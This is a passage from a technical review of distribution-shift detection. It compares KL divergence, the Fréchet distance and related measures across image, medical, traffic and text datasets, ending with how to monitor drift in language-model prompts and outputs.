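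The comparison on news articles is fairer because all five detectors had false-alarm rates of 1% or less with windows of 500 articles. When 10% of the articles came from an unfamiliar science and technology category, DriftLens detected every shifted window, while the other detectors found 10% to 22%. With 5% unfamiliar articles, DriftLens detected 83% of the windows and the others at most 1%. MMD raised almost no false alarms, although its nominal rate was 5%, so a looser threshold might have brought its detection rate closer to that of DriftLens. The results are still strong evidence that the Fréchet distance can detect a new class early.

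DriftLens detected subtler changes less reliably. When 10% of the faces in a window of 1,000 came from unfamiliar ethnic groups, it caught only 19% of the windows, but it caught 95% when the share was 20%.

Its false-alarm rate also exceeded the intended 1% in several cases. On 20 Newsgroups with BERT, it was 8% with windows of 250 items, 11% with 500 and 16% with 1,000. For speech, it rose from 3% to 16% as the windows grew from 500 to 2,000 recordings. A likely reason is that the data used to set the thresholds differed slightly from the supposedly unshifted deployment data. Larger windows make such a difference easier to detect, and drawing more random windows from the same test data doesn't remove the difference.

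Shrinking the reference set also raised the false-alarm rate. On STL-10, a collection of object photographs, using only a fifth of the roughly 6,000 reference images raised the rate from 3% to 42%. With nearly 60,000 news articles, the same reduction raised it only from 1% to 3%.

### Speed, drift curves and example images

DriftLens ran at least five times faster than the methods it was compared with, and never took more than 0.2 seconds per window on a laptop. The reference set can grow to 500,000 items with almost no effect on the running time, because the online phase uses only the stored means and covariances. These timings exclude the time to compute the features, which a deployed classifier has to compute anyway.

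Greco and colleagues also checked whether the distance followed the amount of shifted data over time. They used streams of 100 windows with 1,000 items each and measured the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It averaged 0.88 when 40% of the data suddenly changed, 0.85 when this change came and went, and 0.99 when the shifted share grew gradually.

The two lower correlations, for the sudden and recurring patterns, are about as high as they could be. These streams switch between only two levels of shift, so all windows at the same level tie in the true ranking, but their distances still vary by chance. Even a distance that perfectly separates shifted from unshifted windows would have a correlation of only about 0.87 for the sudden pattern and 0.85 for the recurring one. The shifts were large, so these results don't show that the distance can rank small ones.

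To explain an alarm, DriftLens groups the items in each predicted class by their features and shows typical examples from each group. In the landscape case, one group of images classified as glaciers actually showed the sea.

The numerical evidence for these groups is weaker. Greco and colleagues report a purity of 0.73 to 0.92, where purity is the share of items that match the majority type in their group (shifted or unshifted). If 80% of the items in a class are unshifted, putting the whole class in one group already gives a purity of 0.80.

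### KL and Fréchet on the same features

An appendix to the DriftLens paper comes closest to a direct comparison of the measures. Greco and colleagues kept the features, principal components and threshold rule the same, and replaced the Fréchet distance with other measures between Gaussians. The table shows false alarms on unshifted windows and detections on windows where 10% of the items were shifted. Each window had 500 items.

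| Data | KL: false alarms | KL: detections | Jensen–Shannon: false alarms | Jensen–Shannon: detections | Fréchet: false alarms | Fréchet: detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 2% | 0% | 1% | 14% | 1% | 100% |
| Biographies | 2% | 6% | 2% | 43% | 3% | 100% |
| Landscapes | 10% | 0% | 9% | 7% | 4% | 100% |
| STL-10 objects | 0% | 5% | 2% | 96% | 4% | 100% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 39% | 0% | 99% | 100% | 11% | 92% |

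Across all five datasets, with windows of 500 and 1,000 items, the Fréchet distance scored 0.95 on average, Jensen–Shannon 0.63 and KL 0.26. The false-alarm rates were similar on the news articles and biographies, so a looser threshold can't explain the difference there.

KL divergence did worse than random guessing, which would flag shifted and unshifted windows equally often. On 20 Newsgroups, it flagged 39% of the unshifted windows but none of the windows in which 10% of the discussions were unfamiliar. Adding the unfamiliar discussions must have lowered the estimated divergence.

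This could happen if the calculation used KL(p ‖ q), which contains the inverse of the window's covariance matrix. With 150 components and 500 Gaussian items, that inverse is on average about 1.4 times too large, which inflates the divergence even without a shift. Unfamiliar items can spread the window out in many directions, which shrinks the inverse and lowers the divergence. An alarm that also responded to unusually low values might have caught some of these shifts.

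The appendix also tests the Mahalanobis distance, which compares only the means, scaled by the spread of the data, and its results support this explanation. Its average score was 0.95 on four of the five datasets, close to the Fréchet distance's 0.97. On the fifth, 20 Newsgroups, it flagged every unshifted window. Greco and colleagues attribute the poor results on that dataset to an unbalanced reference set. The Gaussian KL formula contains much the same comparison of means, so its covariance terms probably caused the Gaussian KL's failure.

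The Fréchet distance is clearly a better choice than KL for windows of 500 to 1,000 items with 150 components, though keeping fewer components might help KL a lot. The results don't apply to KL between histograms of predictions, which doesn't use a covariance matrix.

### Monitoring tools on aerial photographs

The shifts in DriftLens's tests were mostly artificial mixtures. Almansour and Tonguz instead used whole collections of aerial photographs that different teams had gathered, and compared detectors from two software libraries, NannyML and Alibi Detect. The NannyML detectors were the KS test, the Wasserstein distance, the Jensen–Shannon distance and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. The last two are related to KL. The Alibi Detect detectors were the same four tests that Greco and colleagues had used. Almansour and Tonguz didn't test KL itself or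 the Fréchet distance.

All three networks lost accuracy on both new collections. On the harder one, ResNet-50 lost 10.3 percentage points and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, lost 7.4, both less than ResNet-18 did.

With ResNet-18 features, only the Cramér–von Mises test worked well with windows of 16 images, while the Hellinger detector needed larger ones. The ranking of detectors varied with the network and the image collection, so choosing a window size from someone else's experiment is risky.

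Without false-alarm rates, the Cramér–von Mises test's high detection rate isn't enough to recommend it. In the DriftLens experiments, the same library's version of the test flagged every unshifted window in all three cases that used VGG16. Those windows were much larger, so the test may raise fewer false alarms with 16 images.

Alibi Detect's KS test ran faster than NannyML's, and MMD, which used a graphics processor, was faster than the tests that ran on an ordinary processor. The timings exclude computing the features and waiting for a window to fill. A few milliseconds of computation would hardly matter for a drone that takes one picture a second, since it needs about a minute to collect 64 pictures, but they could matter for a system that analyses hundreds of images a second.

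### X-rays from before and after COVID-19

Large shifts occur naturally in medical imaging. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the emergence of COVID-19 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The researchers monitored an existing chest X-ray classifier that they had fine-tuned to recognise 14 findings. Because the images came from one hospital system at different times, the study is closer to ordinary monitoring than a comparison between two hospitals would be.

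A pandemic is a demanding test, but the results are hard to interpret because it can change which diseases appear, who comes to hospital and how staff take the images, all within weeks. An alarm after the pandemic arrived would be correct, but we couldn't tell from its date alone which change had caused it. One pandemic is also too few to estimate how often a detector catches such shifts, and estimating its false-alarm rate would require data from many ordinary months.

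Resampling avoids this problem but makes the shifts less realistic. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues could repeat each of their tests 200 times because they built the shifts from existing images. But they evaluated neither KL divergence nor the Fréchet distance, so their study doesn't show which of the two detects shift better.

### Comparisons still missing

The most important missing experiment would compare KL and the Fréchet distance on the same features at equal false-alarm rates. The DriftLens appendix used the same rule to set both measures' thresholds, but their false-alarm rates on 20 Newsgroups were 39% and 11%. It also computed KL only with the Gaussian formula, and the number of components it chose suited the Fréchet distance.

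A better experiment would set each measure's threshold on unshifted windows from the same period and source as the deployment data, then count false alarms on other unshifted windows. It would need many of these windows, because among 500 independent ones, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% will typically raise between 1 and 10 false alarms, so an observed rate of 2% is hard to tell from 1%. It would also report the AUC, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues do, to compare the measures without relying on a threshold. The experiment should also vary the number of components, because KL and the Fréchet distance respond very differently to directions with little variance.

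Permutation tests are another way to compare the measures on equal terms, and they also work for the Fréchet distance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) fits Gaussians to the data and builds permutation tests from KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence. For Jensen–Shannon, it fits another Gaussian to the mixture of the two datasets. It uses these tests as baselines, along with black-box shift detection and MMD with a learned kernel.

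A team choosing a monitor would also want a direct comparison of KL on predictions and the Fréchet distance on features, the way people are most likely to use them. The evidence so far is indirect and comes mainly from KS tests and MMD. The comparison should include windows with an uneven and changing mix of classes. Greco and colleagues note that their windows were nearly balanced, but a hospital can't expect equal numbers of patients with each disease every week.

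## Whether a larger distance means worse performance

An alarm shows that the data have changed, but teams usually want to know whether the model has become less accurate. Under certain conditions, a small distance mathematically rules out a large loss of accuracy, but a large distance never implies one. Evidence that larger distances go with larger losses has to come from experiments, and their results conflict.

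### What a small KL divergence rules out

Under Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can differ between two distributions by at most √(KL/2). A model error is one such event, so if the KL divergence is 0.02, the error rate can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The √(KL/2) limit also holds for the average of any loss between 0 and 1.

If we know the reference error rate, we can get a tighter bound than Pinsker's inequality gives. Whether the model is right depends only on the input and the label, so by the data-processing inequality the KL divergence between the two error rates is also at most 0.02. If the reference error rate is 5%, the deployment error rate can be at most just under 10%, while Pinsker's inequality would allow up to 15%.

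These guarantees require the divergence between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. This divergence is the sum of the divergence between the input distributions and the average divergence between the label distributions given each input. A monitor without labels can estimate only the input part, so the guarantees hold only if there is no concept shift.

The divergence between outputs gives no guarantee about performance. In the earlier example, the share of sick patients rose from 50% to 80% and the model's detection rate fell from 90% to 64%, but its predictions stayed split at about 55/45. The KL divergence between the two distributions of predicted classes was therefore almost zero, even though accuracy fell from 85% to 67%.

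Even for full distributions, the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats, because √(2/2) = 1, which is already the maximum possible value. A low estimate also doesn't prove that the true divergence is low, since a rare new kind of image can make it infinite without appearing in the sample.

### What a small Fréchet distance rules out

The Fréchet distance limits the change in average loss if the average loss at each point in feature space is the same in both datasets and changes by at most K per unit of distance. Suppose we pair each reference case with a deployment case so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible. The average losses at the two points in a pair then differ by at most K times the distance between them. The overall average loss therefore changes between the datasets by at most K times the average distance within pairs. That bound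 is at most K times the square root of the true squared Fréchet distance.

Gelbrich proved that the Gaussian formula gives only a lower bound on that true distance, so we can't put its value into the guarantee. In an earlier example, a feature with a standard normal distribution changed into two clumps centred at 0.9 and −0.9, with the same overall mean and variance. Suppose the model's average loss at feature value z is |z|, which changes by at most 1 per unit of z. The average loss then rises from 0.80 to 0.91, but the formula gives a distance of zero, which would rule out any change if we used it in the guarantee.

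The argument also requires a loss that changes gradually as the features change. Accuracy can jump, because a prediction flips as soon as its score crosses the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and many cases have a predicted probability of 0.51, a tiny change in the features can flip all of their predictions.

### Predicting accuracy from the Fréchet distance

Zilly and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the Fréchet distance between training and test data predicts how much a model's accuracy drops on the test data. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020), Deng and Zheng turned this idea into a method for estimating accuracy on unlabeled data.

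In one study, a classifier tended to be less accurate on datasets with a larger Fréchet distance from its training set. The researchers made thousands of altered copies of a labelled dataset, each with a new background and three of six changes such as rotation, colour and brightness. The objects stayed the same, so the old labels still applied and the researchers could measure the classifier's accuracy on every copy. They calculated the distances using features from the classifier's penultimate layer. Across the copies, the rank correlation between accuracy and distance was about −0.91, both for handwritten digits and for photographs of 12 kinds of object.

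Next they fitted a straight line to the altered copies and used it to predict accuracy on real collections. They also trained a small neural network on the distance and the mean and covariance of the features. The table shows the results in percent. The first two collections contain digits and the other three contain photographs.

| Collection | True accuracy | Predicted by the line | Predicted by the network |
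|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (postal digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The line correctly predicts that the digit classifier does very badly on house numbers. But it ranks the three photograph collections in exactly the wrong order. Caltech is furthest from the training data yet has the highest accuracy. Deng and Zheng explain that Caltech's pictures show prominent objects on simple backgrounds, which makes them easy to classify but unlike the cluttered training photographs.

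The network did better because it could use the kind of change as well as its size. Some of the altered copies may also have had simple backgrounds, so the network could have learned that a large distance of this kind is harmless. But the network needed many more altered copies than the line, which worked about as well with 50 copies as with 1,000.

### Tissue slides and medical scans

*Detecting Domain Shift in Multiple Instance Learning for Digital Pathology*, which introduced the Fréchet Domain Distance, tested for the same link in classifiers that look for breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes. These classifiers divide each slide into patches and give every patch an attention score that sets its influence on the result. The Fréchet Domain Distance averages the features of the 64 patches with the highest scores and then applies the usual formula.

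The researchers trained ten versions of the model and tested them on 302 slides from a hospital in another country. They also divided these slides by surgical procedure and by type of cancer. For each version, they computed the Pearson correlation (how closely points follow a straight line) between the distance and the drop in performance. The correlation averaged 0.70 when the distance was computed from the features of the patches that the model relied on, and 0.49 when it was computed from those of all patches. A measure based on the model's confidence had an average correlation of −0.29, but this varied widely between versions.

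The evidence is weaker than 0.70 makes it seem. Each correlation uses only five datasets, namely the full collection and four overlapping parts of it. Even with five independent points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers also chose the number 64 because it worked best on the same data.

Sample size may also account for some of the correlation. The two parts with the largest drops in performance, with 141 and 68 slides, were also the two smallest, and small samples inflate the Fréchet distance. The models did better on the most common type of cancer than on slides from the original source. The researchers point out that the distance can't distinguish helpful shifts from harmful ones.

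Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, replaced network features with 464 radiomic features, which are standard measurements of brightness and texture. They scored each scan by how far its measurements were from the reference mean, and flagged scans that scored above the 95th percentile of the reference scores. Models did worse on the flagged scans in almost every task tested. This supports the choice of features more than the Fréchet formula, because the score for a single scan doesn't use that formula.

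Many of these shifts were also extreme. A model that outlined bones in CT scans had a Dice score (a measure of overlap, where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.949 on CT scans and 0.007 on MRI scans, a drop so large that predicting it hardly requires a precise distance.

The brain scans are more informative because several models were tested on the same shift. Konz and colleagues trained models on T2 MRI scans and tested them on T1 scans. The Dice score for outlining tumours fell from 0.442 to 0.005, while the AUC for classifying cancer fell only from 0.841 to 0.727. Radiomic features don't depend on the model, so the distance between the scans is the same for both tasks, and no formula that uses only this distance could predict both losses.

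### Tables with labels

Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *TABMF*, also found a high correlation, using a different kind of measure. They adapted networks that make predictions from tables so that each network turns a whole dataset into one vector. They used nine prediction tasks with known shifts, covering subjects such as hospital readmission, income and student performance. For each task, they measured the angle between the vectors for normal and shifted data, and compared it with the published loss of accuracy, averaged over many models. The rank correlation between the angle and the loss was 0.933 for one version of the method and 0.917 for the other.

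TabMF requires labels and isn't a Fréchet distance. Each vector summarises the inputs together with their correct labels, so the distance can reflect concept shift. But a team that has these labels can measure its model's accuracy directly, so TabMF is more useful for comparing datasets before choosing or training a model.

The comparison also covers only nine tasks. Accuracy fell by 35 and 28 percentage points in the two worst cases and by 11 points or less in the other seven. Kamel and colleagues therefore decline to conclude that any of the methods they compared is better than another for this purpose.

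### Natural shifts and the difference of confidences

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested whether a line fitted to artificial shifts also predicts accuracy on natural ones. They fitted a separate line for each of 12 networks trained on ImageNet, using corruptions such as noise, fog and JPEG compression. They then tested the lines on other corruptions and on six natural test sets, including video frames, sketches and newly collected photographs.

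Their own method, the difference of confidences, uses only the model's highest probability for each image. It subtracts the average of these confidences in deployment from their average in the reference set. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy and 85% average confidence on reference data, and its average confidence falls to 70% in deployment. The difference is 15 points, so the simplest version of the method predicts 65% accuracy. Using the deployment confidence directly would give 70%. Subtracting cancels the model's overconfidence, provided it is equally overconfident on both datasets. A fitted line can also adjust for overconfidence that grows with the shift.

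The table shows the average error of the accuracy predictions, in percentage points. The last column is for ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its creators chose because they fool classifiers.

| Method | New corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy hasn't changed | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 7.5 | about 9 | 47.6 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
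| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Difference of confidences, with a fitted line | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |

On new corruptions, the Fréchet distance predicted performance as well as the difference of confidences did. On natural shifts its error tripled, and it did worse than average confidence, which needs no fitting. Its error was still about half that of assuming no change in performance. This study's MMD compares only the mean features, so the result doesn't apply to MMD with a Gaussian kernel.

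Guillory and colleagues conclude that distances don't give reliable estimates, but in one of their comparisons the Fréchet distance did better than the difference of confidences. When they fitted the lines to natural shifts and predicted accuracy on the two groups of corruptions, the Fréchet distance had errors of 5.6 and 4.5 points, compared with 7.0 and 9.6 for the difference of confidences. How the two methods compare therefore depends heavily on the shifts used for fitting.

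The difference of confidences gave less accurate predictions than plain average confidence for two kinds of blur. It also failed badly on ImageNet-A, because classifiers make confident mistakes on those photographs.

### Equal distances with different accuracy

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, found that a classifier's accuracy can differ widely between test sets that are almost equally distant from the training data. Two sets of corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04. A ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy was 61.06% on the first and 46.99% on the second, a drop of 14 percentage points for a 0.3% increase in distance. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) had the same problem, with accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73% at nearly equal distances.

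Distance and error were still strongly correlated overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.97 over all 19 types of corruption at five strengths. But even when the correlation over a wide range is high, predictions for individual datasets can be far off. For this classifier, a straight line explained 86% of the variation in error, so its predictions were typically off by about 37% of the error's standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 15 percentage points, the predictions would typically be off by nearly 6 points.

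Xie and colleagues propose measuring how well the classes remain separated. To compute their dispersion score, they group the deployment images by predicted class and measure how far the centre of each group lies from the centre of all the images. When the groups merge, the model is more likely to confuse the classes. The score needs no reference data and still worked well with 50 images. The table shows the share of the variation in error that a straight-line fit explained, averaged over three networks.

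| Images | Average confidence | Fréchet distance | Dispersion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

On TinyImageNet, the Fréchet distance did better than average confidence, so neither is always better. The dispersion score did best on all three, but all of these shifts were artificial corruptions, on which the Fréchet distance also did well for Guillory and colleagues. The dispersion score also sums the contributions of all the images without dividing by their number. Doubling the window would therefore raise the score even if nothing else changed, so a monitor would need windows of equal size.

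### Severe shifts that did no harm

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, studied two pretrained forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on data from road sensors. They compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with quieter periods, and most sensors with a group in another area. Making these three comparisons in each of three datasets gave nine shifts. Their main measure was the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average gap between paired readings when the readings are paired to make that average as small as possible. They didn't test KL divergence or the Fréchet distance.

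In seven of the nine cases, the models' errors stayed the same or fell. The shift that did the most harm over time was from weekdays to weekends in San Diego. It had the smallest distance in that collection, 55.1, but raised the average error by 29% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TimesFM. The shift from rush hours to quieter periods had the largest distance, 142.2, and the errors fell by about a third. Over all nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and added error was −0.47. With so few cases, this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that larger shifts do more harm.

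Bishi and colleagues trace the mismatch to how these models process their inputs. The models subtract the mean of the recent readings and divide by the standard deviation before making a forecast, then reverse both steps. If every sensor counts 50 more cars, the distance between the old and new raw readings is 50, but the forecast also rises by 50, so the error stays the same.

That is a convincing reason not to compare raw readings, but it doesn't fully explain the negative correlation, which remained when the researchers computed the distances on standardised readings. Some conditions are also easier to forecast. When the researchers adjusted for this by measuring each model against a simple historical average, the correlation was almost exactly zero.

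Whether a larger distance means worse performance also depends on how one measures error. For Chronos-2, the shift to quieter periods in San Diego reduced the error measured in cars but raised the percentage error by 63%, because there were fewer cars on the road.

### Why the results conflict

The studies with high correlations mostly compare weaker and stronger versions of similar changes. More blur moves the features further and causes more wrong predictions, so distance and error rise together. But the accuracy lost per unit of distance depends on the kind of change. Suppose blur lowers accuracy by 5 points for every 10 units of distance, while brightening lowers it by 1 point. Within either kind, distance predicts accuracy perfectly. But if a monitor measures a distance of 20 and the cause is unknown, the loss could be 10 points or 2. Thousands of test sets don't solve this if they all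 come from the same few transformations.

A distance is also never negative, so it cannot show whether a shift makes the task easier or harder. Caltech's simple backgrounds, the common type of breast cancer and quiet roads all differed from the reference data in ways that made the task easier. The difference of confidences can be negative, so it can predict an improvement.

The relation between distance and performance looks weaker when several models are combined, because each has its own feature scale. Guillory and colleagues found the Fréchet distance nearly uninformative when they plotted all 12 networks together, but much more informative for a single network. A team monitoring one frozen model avoids this problem, but has to fit the relation again after retraining.

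Features tied to the task also help. In the pathology study, using only the patches that the model relied on gave a better result than using all patches, and the raw road readings included changes that the forecasting models removed. But Guillory et al. and Xie et al. used the classifier's own penultimate features and still found large errors. Features can move far in directions that hardly affect the predictions, as Badea et al. showed for chest X-rays, or move only slightly but cross a boundary between classes.

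Several of the results depend on few independent datasets: five in the pathology study, nine for TabMF, nine for traffic and six natural test sets for ImageNet. Individual cases can show that a large distance may be harmless, but we can't tell from a handful of correlations how often that happens.

### Using a distance to decide what to label

A distance above a well-calibrated threshold is good evidence that the data have changed. This is a reason to investigate, but not enough to claim that accuracy has fallen by a particular amount. A low distance is weak evidence that the model is still accurate, and it covers only the kinds of change that the chosen features reflect.

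A team that knows what kind of shift to expect can use distance to estimate accuracy. Suppose a hospital's scanners slowly lose sharpness between services. The team can blur labelled images by different amounts, measure both distance and accuracy, and fit a curve. To test the curve, it should leave out whole kinds of change when fitting and check the predictions on those. Leaving out random images instead would make the curve look too accurate. Even this test may be optimistic, since the Fréchet distance did well on unfamiliar corruptions in the ImageNet experiments but much worse on natural shifts.

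A small random sample of labelled deployment data usually tells you more about performance than a distance does. Suppose the true accuracy is 50%, where sampling error is largest. An estimate from a dozen labelled images is off by about 11 points on average, which matches the Fréchet distance's error on natural shifts in the study by Guillory and colleagues. About 64 labelled images match the 5-point error of the difference of confidences. Labelling more images reduces the error further, but a line that doesn't fit the new kind of shift stays wrong however many unlabelled images are collected.

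Labels also show whether performance has risen or fallen and which mistakes the model makes, and they can reveal concept shift. Bishi and colleagues used labelled validation data to pick the best forecaster for each condition. For San Diego weekends, they picked the historical average, which had an error of 21.6 cars per 15 minutes, compared with 23.8 for TimesFM and 26.1 for Chronos-2.

When labels are expensive or slow to get, the distance can help a team choose which cases to label. The team might label the most cases in the windows that differ most from the reference set. It should also label some cases from windows that look normal, because a team that checked only the largest distances would have missed the San Diego weekends.

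## Applying the measures to language models

A language model writes free text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas an image classifier chooses among a fixed set of classes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token answers, which is far too many for a histogram of whole answers. Answers also depend on the prompts, so if answers get longer in March, the model may have changed, or users may have started asking harder questions. Companies often keep their training data secret, so a monitoring team may need another reference, such as last month's prompts or the prompts in a test set.

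Both measures still work if the team first reduces the text to something it can compare. The team can sort prompts or answers into categories and compare each category's share, fit Gaussians to text embeddings and compare those, or compare the next-token probabilities that two versions of a model give after the same prompts. This choice determines which changes the monitor can detect.

| What the team compares | Can detect new users or topics | Can detect a new model or serving setup |
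|---|---|---|
| Categories or embeddings of prompts | Yes | No |
| Categories or embeddings of answers | Yes | Yes |
| Next-token probabilities on fixed prompts | No | Yes |

The measures in the first two rows require the network that labels or embeds the text to stay frozen. If the team embeds prompts with the deployed model, a model update will move the embeddings even when the prompts haven't changed.

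### Sorting prompts into categories

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a monitor that a Microsoft team built for an assistant in a cloud-based office suite. Privacy rules prevent the team from reading most users' prompts, so a language model inside the production system labels each prompt on 17 dimensions, such as the type of request, the subject and the formality. Software records four more, including length and language, and only these labels leave the production system.

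ProxyDrift compares the labels of production prompts with those of an offline evaluation set, the prompts used to test the assistant. For each dimension, it computes the Jensen–Shannon distance by dividing the divergence by ln 2 and taking the square root, which gives a value between 0 and 1. ProxyDrift uses this distance because it reacts strongly when a category that is common in production is missing from the test set.

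To make the distances easier to interpret, ProxyDrift repeatedly shuffles the test set's shares among the categories and computes

alignment = 1 − (actual distance) / (average distance after shuffling),

with negative values set to zero. Suppose 70% of production prompts ask for writing, 20% for editing and 10% for a summary, while the test set has 55%, 25% and 20%. The distance is 0.144. The average over all six ways of assigning the test set's shares to the categories is 0.347, so the alignment is 0.58. Levit and colleagues call scores below one third bad and scores of at least two thirds good, so this one is in between.

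This shuffling moves shares between categories, whereas a permutation test would move prompts between datasets. The score is therefore the same whether the shares come from 50 prompts or 50,000, so the team would need a separate test to rule out sampling chance.

ProxyDrift then takes a weighted average of the alignment scores over the dimensions. Experts set the weights, and the method reduces them for dimensions that largely repeat others. For requests to create Excel files, the old hand-written test set had an overall alignment of 0.284 with a week of production traffic from April 2026. The team also built a synthetic test set, which had an alignment of 0.917, by drawing combinations of labels from production statistics and having a language model write prompts to match.

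The assistant did worse on the synthetic set. Its accuracy score fell from 4.29 to 3.71 and its reliability score from 3.85 to 3.44, both rated from 1 to 5 by another language model.

A gap between test prompts and production prompts matters because a test average depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an assistant scores 4.5 on simple spreadsheets and 3.0 on complicated ones. If 80% of the test prompts ask for simple spreadsheets, its test average is 4.2. If only 40% of real requests are simple, its average on those requests is 3.6. The test result can be misleading even if nothing changes after deployment, since the test set may never have matched the traffic.

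Levit and colleagues conclude that the old test set inflated the assistant's scores. That is plausible, but the new prompts were also synthetic and may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the mix of tasks. A language model asked to tell synthetic prompts from human ones was right 54% of the time, or 65% when it had a list of typical signs. The prompts therefore look fairly natural, but this doesn't show that they are as difficult as real ones. Reweighting the old test prompts to match production would help separate the two explanations, at least for the kinds of request in the old set.

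The alignment of 0.917 is also partly built in, because the team drew the labels from the same production statistics it used to compute the score. A simpler version that drew each label independently reached 0.897. This version can produce unlikely combinations, such as a legal document in a casual tone, but the score doesn't penalise these directly because it compares one dimension at a time.

Errors in the labels can hide shifts too. To check the labels, the team had a language model write prompts to match known labels, then ran the classifier on those prompts. The classifier often labelled curiosity and uncertainty as neutral, so the monitor might show little change if more users became uncertain. A nearly singular confusion matrix hides label shift for the same reason.

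### Comparing embeddings of prompts

A language model produces a vector for every token, and averaging the final layer's vectors over a prompt gives one embedding per prompt. A team can then compute the Fréchet distance as it would for images. Another option is MAUVE, which was designed to compare machine-written text with human text. MAUVE groups the embeddings into clusters, uses the clusters as bins, and computes the KL divergence of each dataset from mixtures of the two. The mixtures keep the divergences finite, as the average does in the Jensen–Shannon divergence. MAUVE is 1 when the datasets match and approaches 0 as they become more different.

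In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) applied MAUVE to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They built 192 pairs of training and deployment data. In 64 pairs, the deployment prompts came from a later period than the training prompts. In 56, the deployment prompts came from a different group of users, defined by when people started using the service and how heavily they used it. In the other 72, the deployment prompts came from a different place, such as Tokyo instead of California.

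Three other measures also compare the new prompts with the old ones. The Δ-score measures how typical the new prompts are of the old ones, and BLEU counts the word sequences the two sets share. Perplexity measures how improbable the new prompts are under a model trained on the old ones.

To measure how shift affects performance, the researchers fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They compared each model trained on shifted data with a matched model, whose training data came from the same source as the deployment prompts. Both models answered 100 deployment prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The table shows averages over the three base models. Lower values of the first three measures mean more shift, and the last two columns show how often the model trained on shifted data lost or won. The remaining comparisons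 were mostly ties.

| Change | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |

Perplexity was the least useful measure. It was slightly lower for new user groups than for random samples, which would mean there was no shift.

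Both the shift and the loss rate tended to rise as the gap between the training and deployment periods grew. But the size of the shift did not predict the loss rate across different kinds of change. New user groups shifted the prompts less than time did, yet with their prompts the models lost almost every comparison that wasn't a tie. Image corruptions present the same problem, because the accuracy lost per unit of distance depends on the kind of change.

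The experiment's design may explain part of the contrast. In the time comparisons, the matched model trained on all periods up to and including the deployment period, so its training data covered much of the same time as the other model's. In the other comparisons, the two models trained on different groups or places, so their training data differed more.

Seegmiller and Preum describe the average loss rate of 73% as a large performance drop. A loss rate measures how often the judge preferred the other answer, but not how much better that answer was. For shifts over time, the models' loss rate was only about 7 percentage points higher than their win rate.

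The extreme result for places may partly reflect individual users. Both of the Pennsylvania prompts the paper quotes are requests for scripts about college sports, which suggests a few prolific users could dominate a region's data. Sampling all of a user's prompts together, instead of single prompts, would show how much this matters. One pair of places gave a less extreme result. With training prompts from Tokyo and deployment prompts from California, MAUVE was 0.54 and the loss rate was 77%.

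Seegmiller and Preum didn't test the Fréchet distance, but the DriftLens experiments tested it on text embeddings. It detected unfamiliar news topics well but raised too many false alarms on online discussions. These experiments are good evidence that the Fréchet distance can detect new topics in text. They are weak evidence about open-ended chatbot prompts, because they used classifiers with a fixed set of topics or professions, and chatbot prompts vary much more even when there is no shift.

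### Comparing next-token probabilities

To check whether the model itself has changed, a team can give the old and new versions the same prompts and compare their next-token probabilities. Suppose the prompt asks whether a clause in a contract is valid. The old version gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.1, and the new version gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

KL(old ‖ new) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.109 + 0 − 0.069 = 0.040.

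For longer answers, nobody can add up terms for every possible text, so the team estimates the divergence from samples:

1. Sample an answer to each prompt from the old version.
2. Run the prompt and the answer through both versions, and record the log-probability that each version gives to every token in the answer.
3. Subtract the new log-probability from the old one for each token, and add up the differences over the answer.
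4. Average the totals over all the answers.

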